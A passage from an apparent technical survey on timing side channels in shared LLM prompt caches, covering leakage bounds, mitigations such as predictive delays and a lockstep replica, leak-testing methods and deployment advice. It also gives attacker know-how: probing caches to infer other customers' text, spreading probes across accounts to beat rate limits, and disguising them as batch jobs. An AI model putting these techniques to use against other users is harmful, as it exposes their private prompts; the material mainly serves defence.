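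Suppose Maria sends a document that k other accounts have also sent, and the cache makes her response faster. If the service is secure at level ε, replacing the document with random text in one of those accounts' requests changes what Maria sees by at most ε, because she could have been the attacker. After we do this for all k accounts, one at a time, Maria can't benefit from anyone else's copy, and what she sees has changed by at most kε in total.

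Any measure of how well the service works for her, with values in a range of width R, can therefore improve on average by at most

R × k × ε.

This applies even if Maria is honest, because an attacker in her place could notice any improvement that she could. With ε = 0, she gains nothing from text others wrote, though she can still reuse her own.

The table shows the limit for ε = 0.01. The middle column applies to any event Maria can observe, such as getting the first token within half a second. The last column applies if her delays are always between 0 and 2 seconds.

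| Other accounts that sent the text | Largest change in the chance of an event | Largest average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percentage point | 20 ms |
| 10 | 10 percentage points | 200 ms |
| 100 or 1,000 | No limit | No limit |

At 100 accounts, kε reaches 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out, because no probability can change by more than 1. The bound can stop being useful with far fewer accounts. A 1,024-token hit saves about 68 milliseconds on an L40S, so if delays range over 2 seconds, the time limit allows the whole saving with four or more accounts. A small saving is hard to notice when delays vary this much for other reasons. The limit on probabilities matters more on a quiet server, where a fast response is unmistakable.

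The same arithmetic applies to groups of victims. A leakage of 0.01 protects each account, but an attacker may still be able to find out whether anyone in a company with 100 accounts used a document.

The theorem covers only users within the rate limits, and it assumes the victims' later requests don't depend on the content of the answers they get. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the benefit to very heavy users while hiding it from everyone else.

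### Cloud storage faces the same choice

Cloud storage services had this problem before LLM caches did. To avoid storing the same file twice, a service can have the user's software send a hash of the file first, then request the file only if the service has no copy. If the software doesn't have to upload the file, the user learns that somebody has already stored it.

In 2010, Harnik and colleagues proposed that a storage server ask for each file a secret, random number of times before skipping the upload. If this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, one earlier upload makes the requests stop just one upload sooner, which gives an attacker an advantage of about 0.01. But users then upload a popular file about 50 times instead of once. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2016) prove in *Side channels in deduplication* that some such trade-off between security and efficiency is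 unavoidable.

*Definitions for Plaintext-Existence Hiding in Cloud Storage* (Boyd, Davies and colleagues) extends this to an attacker who knows that one of several files exists and wants to know which. In the paper's example, the attacker has a colleague's employment contract except for the salary, and tries every possible figure. The paper proves that hiding whether a single file exists also limits this attack. With 100 equally likely salaries and an advantage of 0.01 in detecting whether a single file exists, the attacker's chance of picking the right salary rises from 1% to at most 2%.

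The storage rule also shows that a cache can reach the limit on Maria's benefit. If an LLM cache shared a text only after a random number of accounts, from 1 to 100, had sent it, k earlier accounts would give her a k% chance of a hit, which matches the table. Sun and Xiao don't make this comparison, but it suggests that a service could process popular text quickly while revealing little about any one account.

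But the rule doesn't meet their full definition. An attacker with 100 accounts can send the text from all of them, which guarantees that the cache shares it. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send a request, the timing of other requests queued behind the victim's reveals whether the victim's request hit the cache.

### Releasing results on a predicted schedule

Older defences against timing attacks try to hide from users the time a system saves. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator, a component between a program and its users that delays outputs so that their timing can carry only a limited amount of information. The operator can choose any limit, but a lower one makes the system slower.

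Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, extended this to services with many clients, and Isonomy's prediction mode builds on their version. Information escapes only when an output isn't ready by its predicted time. For a single cache probe, the attacker's advantage is therefore at most

chance of a late response after a hit + chance of a late response after a miss.

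Sun and Xiao applied this defence to their recordings, using a predictor that was given the attacker's arrangement of requests in advance. On an idle server, the defence's most cautious setting kept the advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. But at that setting, responses after a hit arrived on average 10 to 12 milliseconds later than they would have with a separate cache for each account.

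The results were worse when the attacker sized requests to fill whole steps. For cache hits of 16 and 256 tokens, the bound on the attacker's advantage was still 0.17 and 0.32, although responses arrived 167 and 298 milliseconds later than with separate caches. With other customers' traffic on the server, the defence lowered the bound to 0.1 in only two of eight tests, and in those two it added more than half a second. A real attacker might do less well than these upper bounds allow, but the defence can't guarantee a smaller leak.

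### A replica that never uses other people's text

Zero leakage is possible in principle on a single instance. Sun and Xiao's construction runs a replica of the scheduler alongside the real engine. The replica receives the same requests but treats every cache hit on another account's text as a miss. It determines which requests belong in each step and when the step ends, without running the model.

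The real engine runs the same steps but skips processing any text it can take from other accounts' cache entries. It then waits for the replica's step to end before releasing the results and starting the next step, so a cache hit doesn't change when anyone's response goes out. If a full step takes 156 milliseconds and a hit removes 68 milliseconds of work, the GPU finishes after about 88 milliseconds and idles for the other 68.

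The engine has to use the replica's timetable for rejections, usage reports and bills as well. It must keep every block the replica would have kept in its cache. Otherwise, sharing could free memory and let users' own text stay cached longer, which they could detect.

The proof makes the same assumption about the victims' later requests as the theorem, and it has three further premises:

- Every real step finishes by the time its replica step ends.
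- An answer depends only on its own request and random seed, which requires a batch-invariant engine.
- The engine releases results at exactly the planned times and handles errors on the replica's timetable.

Releasing results at exact times is difficult. Sun and Xiao ran the matrix multiplications of Llama-3.1-8B on an L40S and released each step's results at a fixed deadline. With no safety margin, an attacker had an advantage of 0.98, because the GPU ran faster after an idle period and so missed fewer deadlines after a hit. A 5% margin hid the difference in one run. In a second run, margins of 3%, 5% and 7% left an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57, although every result was ready by its deadline. The release timer had overshot by an amount that depended on how long the GPU had been idle, and that amount varied by only about 10 microseconds on average.

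Even when the construction works, sharing gives users no benefit and the provider no extra capacity. The provider gets some idle GPU time, which saves electricity. It could also use that time for its own work, as long as this never delays a customer's response. To save electricity without creating a new signal, it would have to lock the GPU's clock speed so that idle time doesn't make later steps faster.

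### Why privacy needs idle time

Researchers working on shared schedulers had already found that privacy and speed conflict. They studied how much one user can learn about when another is active, rather than about what a cache contains. In both cases, the attacker's evidence is how long their own jobs wait.

A work-conserving scheduler never idles while work is waiting. *Delay optimal policies offer very little privacy* (Kadloor and Kiyavash, 2013) proves a limit on how much privacy any such scheduler can offer. First-come-first-served scheduling, which LLM engines use by default, offers very little privacy. Taking one job from each user in turn offers the most that a work-conserving scheduler can. *Scheduling with privacy constraints* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2012) concludes that a scheduler must sometimes idle to offer the most privacy.

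The alternative is to give each user fixed time slots, even when they have nothing to run. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (2013) compares the two approaches for one user who sends 0.45 jobs per unit of time and another who sends 0.2. Fixed slots gave the most privacy but made jobs wait much longer. If the server can finish one job per unit of time, it is busy 65% of the time when the users share it freely. If each user gets half the slots instead, the first user fills 90% of theirs while most of the second user's stay empty.

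Not every user has to accept this slowdown. *Packet scheduling with optional client privacy*, by Beams, Kannan and Angel, describes a scheduler for network switches that isolates only the clients who ask for it and performs well.

### Why padding costs more as time passes

Each step of the lockstep replica also needs a set duration, but the provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken.

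Suppose a step would take between 150 and 151 milliseconds without a cache hit. A replica step of 150.5 milliseconds might be too short, so the provider has to allow 151. If the text isn't cached, the engine runs the whole step and finishes after, say, 150.3 milliseconds. Releasing the result then would show that the work really ran, so the engine has to wait until 151 milliseconds in this case too.

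Every step that might contain a hit needs this extra wait, even if it contains none. Sun and Xiao prove this for any zero-leakage design that keeps the engine's normal schedule, doesn't replace the skipped work with other work, and can only pause or hold results. The proof assumes a constant queue of prompts that fills every step, so the delays accumulate as each step pushes back the next.

They compare this cost with the time that a single hit saves. If every step might contain a hit, the two are equal after

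time saved by the hit / uncertainty as a share of the step's duration.

The table works this out for two ranges of uncertainty. The first, 0.13% to 0.77%, comes from using a table of measured step durations and ignores the effect of idle time on the GPU. The second, 8% to 16%, is the error of a simpler formula for TTFT.

| Uncertainty | 1,024-token hit, saves 68 ms | 4,096-token hit, saves about 300 ms |
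|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 52 s | 231 s |
| 0.77% | 9 s | 39 s |
| 8% | 0.9 s | 3.8 s |
| 16% | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |

With the simpler formula, the waits use up the time saved by a 1,024-token hit within a second. More frequent hits spread the same waits over more savings, but they don't recover the lost capacity, because the time saved is idle time that customers can't use. At an uncertainty of 0.77%, the server loses slightly less than 1% of its throughput regardless of the number of hits.

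A provider can reduce the slowdown by predicting step durations more accurately or by learning the durations of recurring steps. SGLang's fixed-size chunks could make that easier. The proof also doesn't cover schedulers that reorder requests, as Isonomy's execution mode does when it moves waiting requests into the space a cache hit leaves.

### How Isonomy can keep nearly all the throughput

Isonomy's prediction mode hides hits but keeps about 98% of full sharing's throughput. This does not contradict these limits, because one hit affects three different things: the provider's capacity, the user's own response time and the load that other users encounter.

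| | Lockstep replica | Isonomy, prediction mode |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's capacity | No gain from sharing, minus the cost of padding | Nearly the same as full sharing |
| User's own hidden hit | No faster than a miss | No faster than a miss |
| Queues for other users | As long as without sharing | Nearly as short as with full sharing |
| Can other users detect the hit? | No, if the premises hold | Only if they can detect the change in load |

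Isonomy removes the direct benefit by delaying hidden hits by about a third of a second on average. But the GPU moves on to the next request immediately, so everyone's queue gets shorter. Under Sun and Xiao's stricter definition, the shorter queue is also a benefit from other accounts' text, and therefore a signal. They accept it in *Isonomy* because they found no sign on three commercial services that customers could detect one another's load.

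Neither paper reconciles the two results in detail, but the theorem itself leaves room for both. Suppose sharing shortens the queues so much that any user would notice if it stopped. The total difference between a service with sharing and one without is then close to 1. If V accounts contribute shared text, the theorem requires an average leakage of at least

1 / V per account.

With ten accounts, this is 0.1, but with 1,000 it is only 0.001. A large service could therefore make everyone's queue noticeably shorter while revealing almost nothing about any one customer. Sun and Xiao do not report this result. It is an inference from the theorem, which gives only the smallest possible leak. The actual leak could be much larger for some accounts, especially if an attacker can choose a quiet moment.

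The way queues recover makes a small leak plausible. For an instance that processes requests one at a time in order of arrival, Sun and Xiao prove in *Isonomy* that extra work delays later requests by

the extra work − the time the instance would otherwise have been idle since then.

A miss adds 68 milliseconds of work compared with a 1,024-token hit. The difference lasts about 136 milliseconds on average on an instance that is busy half the time, and about 680 milliseconds at 90% load. To detect it, an attacker's request has to reach the same instance within that time. If a service chose among 1,000 instances at random, a request would reach the right one once in 1,000 attempts. Routing that sends similar prompts to the same instance could make a match much more likely.

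The commercial measurements can't confirm a leak as small as 0.001, because noise alone could produce their upper bounds of 0.019 to 0.037. That noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials. In Sun and Xiao's probe tests, the noise was 0.029 with 9,000 hits and 9,000 misses, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 7.6 million of each.

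## Measuring the leak and choosing a configuration

How much a cache leaks and how much a defence slows responses depend on the model, the traffic and the number of instances, so operators should measure both on their own service. The leak is harder to measure because a badly designed test can give false positives or false negatives.

### Testing for a leak

Sun and Xiao's test for *Isonomy* is a good template. The tester owns both the victim's account and the attacker's. In each trial, a coin toss determines whether the victim sends text A or an unrelated text B of the same length. Shortly after the victim gets a response, the attacker sends A once, with a new ending, and records the TTFT. The server has done the same amount of work for the victim either way, so a consistent difference in the attacker's times is evidence that the cache is responsible.

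Every trial needs new random text, because the probe puts A into the cache. It also needs new accounts if the defence records each account's behaviour, as Mirage does.

The tester picks a cut-off time using half of the trials and calculates the advantage from the other half. Using the same trials for both inflates the advantage, because the cut-off is fitted partly to noise. Sun and Xiao demonstrated this by splitting about 9,000 misses at random into two groups, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. When they sorted the times into 2,048 narrow ranges and guessed the more common group in each, the apparent advantage was 0.375.

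The number of trials determines how small a leak the test can rule out. With 1,000 hits and 1,000 misses, noise alone can produce an upper bound of 0.088 on the advantage. By the square-root rule from the previous section, confirming that the advantage is below 0.01 would take roughly 76,000 of each, or 42 hours at one trial per second. Large leaks take far fewer trials to detect. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao needed 37 to 66 trials of each kind to establish an advantage above 0.94 at up to half load. An operator should therefore decide how much leakage is acceptable before choosing the number of trials, because almost any defence would pass a small test that only requires that no leak be detected.

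The test also has to detect hits with the defence switched off. If it can't, a negative result with the defence on means little.

Leaks are clearest at low load, so the tester should start on an idle server and analyse each load level separately. Mixing load levels hides the signal, because queueing changes response times more than a short cache hit does. An attacker can partly correct for queueing by comparing each probe with others sent at about the same time. When Sun and Xiao did this for 7,168-token texts on unprotected servers, the upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.45, compared with at most 0.24 without the correction. Pennas and colleagues give a more detailed picture by measuring hits and misses in steps of one request per second and 50 prompt tokens.

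The attacker should also send unrelated requests just before and after the probe, since their timing can reveal a hit that isn't visible in the probe's own response. The analysis should look for slower responses as well as faster ones. Sun and Xiao found an example in Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with linear attention, a kind that needs less computation. When another account has cached the beginning of a prompt, vLLM can interrupt prefill at the end of that text to save some data. A request that reuses nothing then takes 11 to 25 milliseconds longer, and the times with and without the interruption don't overlap.

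If a defence changes only the timing of responses, the tester doesn't need to run a new experiment for every setting. They can record an unprotected server's traffic once, then calculate when the server would have sent each response under each setting and repeat the analysis.

### What a positive result is worth to an attacker

Even with an advantage close to 1, most of an attacker's positive results can be wrong if few of the candidate texts are in the cache. The share that is right equals

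pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of candidates in the cache (the base rate), T the detection rate and F the false-positive rate.

Sun and Xiao's single-probe attack had a false-positive rate of 0.13%, or up to 0.61% allowing for sampling error. The 62% and 14% mentioned earlier are the shares of positives that would be correct at the higher rate if an attacker tested 10,000 candidates. If 100 of the candidates are in the cache, the attacker gets nearly 100 true positives and about 60 false ones, so about 62% are correct. If only 10 are in the cache, the attacker gets nearly 10 true positives and about 61 false ones, so about 14% are correct.

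The table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming the attack detects every cached text. The last column uses the highest rate measured through an encrypted proxy.

| Candidates in the cache | F = 0.13% | F = 0.61% | F = 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 62% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 14% | 3% |

False positives therefore protect mainly against attackers who search long lists. If an attacker already has good reason to suspect that a company is using a particular document (the first row), a positive result is almost conclusive. An attacker can also test again after the text has left the cache. If the victim uses the text regularly and errors are independent, a second positive raises the 14% probability to about 96%.

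The base rate depends on how long the provider keeps text. A document used once a week is in the cache 0.05% of the time with five-minute retention and 14% of the time with 24-hour retention. If F is 0.61%, a positive result from a probe sent at a random moment would be right 8% of the time with five-minute retention and 96% of the time with 24-hour retention. Shorter retention makes a search less reliable even if timing differences stay the same, but customers also reuse less of their own text.

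Even when a probe correctly detects cached text, that text may not have come from the victim. In the retrieval test on Wikipedia articles, 1.9% to 2.8% of probes identified a wrong passage as cached, partly because earlier probes had cached it.

### Measuring how much customers share

Before choosing a defence, an operator needs to know how much reuse crosses trust domains. To measure this, the operator can log each prompt's block labels with the customer's identity, then replay the log through a simulated cache of the right size, with and without sharing between customers. The operator should protect this log like the prompts themselves, because anyone who obtains it can use the labels to check guesses about the prompts.

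The fraction of reuse that crosses trust domains is (H − h) / H, where H is again the cached share with full sharing and h is the cached share with separation. With each account as a separate trust domain, this fraction was 3% in Sun and Xiao's artificial workload of mostly conversations and 19% in their artificial workload with more shared documents.

When most prompt tokens come from the cache, a small loss of reuse can add a lot of computation. If separation reduces the cached share from 95% to 90%, the server has to compute twice as many prompt tokens. This matters especially for agents, which resend the same long history at every step.

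### A service that needs 100 shared instances

Suppose a service needs 100 prefill instances when all customers share one unprotected cache. Dividing 100 by another configuration's relative throughput gives the number of instances that configuration would need. The table uses the saturated throughput that Sun and Xiao measured for *Isonomy*. Prediction mode delays cache hits that would reveal other customers' text, and execution mode reserves the GPU time saved by those hits for other work.

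| Configuration | Mostly conversations | More shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing, no protection | 100 | 100 |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 102 | 102 |
| Account isolation | 106 | 125 |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 208 | 193 |
| Request isolation, no reuse | 262 | 230 |

When traffic is mostly conversations, prediction mode saves about four instances compared with account isolation, which may not be enough to justify building and maintaining it. When traffic includes more shared documents, it saves more than 20. The prediction mode gateway used nearly half a processor core for 32 emulated instances, so 100 instances would probably need several gateway processes.

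These figures cover only prefill, so in a service that uses 40 of its 100 GPUs for prefill, account isolation would add about two or ten GPUs rather than six or 25. The ratios also come from tests on two instances. At the ratio of 85% to 86% estimated earlier for 4,096 instances, prediction mode would need about 117 GPUs rather than 102.

### How the latency target changes the answer

Prediction mode saves hardware but slows down hits. In the conversation workload, the delay averages about 200 milliseconds over all requests, but it is 340 milliseconds for hits and 19 for misses, so an operator should measure the two separately.

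Goodput shows whether the delay matters for a given target. Matching 100 shared instances at targets of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds would take 106 to 115 instances instead of 102, based on the earlier goodput figures for the workload with more shared documents.

Adding instances isn't enough to meet some latency targets. An L40S takes at least 670 milliseconds to compute a 10,000-token prompt, so a hidden hit on that prompt can't meet a half-second target, even on an idle server. Account isolation can meet the target when customers reuse their own text. Prediction mode can too if each account is a sharing group, but an attacker inside an account can then detect hits by its other users.

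### Paying for isolation only where it matters

Request isolation needs far fewer instances if the operator uses it only for sensitive data. Suppose a tenth of the prompt tokens in the conversation workload belong to medical or legal requests. Isolating each of those requests and separating the rest by account would take about 121 instances instead of 262. This assumes that the sensitive requests would otherwise reuse text as often as the rest.

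Isolating every conversation instead would take about 118 instances, using the earlier estimate of 85% throughput. This protects users who share an account from one another, and nobody has to classify their data. For most applications where many people share one account, it is probably a better default than recognising sensitive requests.

### Choosing by type of deployment

A company that runs its own model on one or two instances shouldn't rely on delayed responses, because requests queued behind a cache hit can still reveal the hit. vLLM's *Security* documentation says that single-tenant deployments don't need a cache salt. That is reasonable if every employee is allowed to know what the others are working on. A law firm whose teams must keep client information from one another is a single tenant with several trust domains, and should give each team its own salt.

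Such a company also has to prevent direct access to the server. vLLM's optional API key doesn't protect every endpoint, and one of the unprotected endpoints runs the model, so someone on the internal network could send probes without credentials. vLLM recommends a proxy that exposes only the necessary endpoints, and the same proxy can add the salts. Traffic between vLLM machines, including KV cache transfers, also needs an isolated network because vLLM doesn't encrypt it by default.

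A public API should at least isolate accounts. Whether it should also share cached text between accounts and delay the hits depends on how much text the accounts have in common and whether customers can detect one another's load. Load detection is cheap to test, since Sun and Xiao tested three commercial services for about $141 at list prices. They also recommend that providers accept an isolation key from customers, because only the customer knows which of its users or teams should be separate. A public API also needs packet padding.

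Resellers need a separate cache boundary for each of their customers. For multi-tenant deployments, vLLM recommends including a salt in every request and using long random values, such as 256 bits. If the provider doesn't offer a guaranteed salt, the reseller can use a method that NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends, which is to place a unique session identifier early in the prompt. This works without the provider's help because a prefix cache can't reuse anything after the first difference between prompts, but only if the identifier is unpredictable and the application adds it.

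The identifier, like a salt, is best placed after the public instructions and before anything private. Private content includes details the application adds to a prompt, such as the date, which NVIDIA warns attackers may also target.

On an agent platform, one person's tasks may need protection from each other, because a hijacked agent can probe the cache under its owner's account. Giving each task its own salt, placed after the public instructions, separates the tasks and still lets an agent reuse its own cached history. Tasks that work on the same documents can share a salt if the owner accepts that information may leak between them.

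Agents that handle screenshots or other images need one more precaution. vLLM lets a client choose an identifier for each image so that the server doesn't have to hash the file. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, the server gives both of them results based on the image that arrived first. An attacker who guesses an identifier can therefore get output derived from another customer's image without measuring response times. vLLM recommends random identifiers, with a cache salt as additional protection.

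### The case for treating the risk as low

Official ratings suggest that prefix-cache leaks are a minor problem. *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the official CVE record of the flaw, scores it 2.6 out of 10, assuming that the attack is complex, requires an account and some action by another user, and reveals only limited information. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation and that attackers couldn't easily automate the attack.

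There are good practical reasons for a low rating. The attacker has to guess the text, reach the right instance before the text leaves the cache, and then work out who used it. Account isolation, which the large providers already use, stops the attack between unrelated customers. The attacks described so far were also research experiments, not criminal data thefts.

However, the rating describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for what a particular service has in its cache. OSV also rates the flaw as low, though its entry reports near-perfect detection of an eight-token match. Under the standard scoring formula, changing only the impact on confidentiality from low to high raises the score from 2.6 to 4.8, which counts as medium. Medium would be a fairer rating for a relay whose customers upload unpublished contracts. CISA's assessment also predates Sun and Xiao's single-probe attack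 by about 18 months.

Checking 1,000 candidates with that attack would cost only about $20 at $1 per million input tokens, since each probe and the requests around it use about 17,000 to 22,000 tokens. Rate limits are a greater obstacle, because the attacker has to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds for a 1,024-token text at half load. If the provider enforces its per-minute limits second by second, a single account would need an allowance of about 3,000 requests per minute, but the attacker can spread the requests over several accounts.

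The lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that nobody is doing this. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can disguise the requests as an ordinary batch job, such as one that sorts long documents and asks for a single token about each. A provider that blocked this pattern would also block honest customers with similar jobs.
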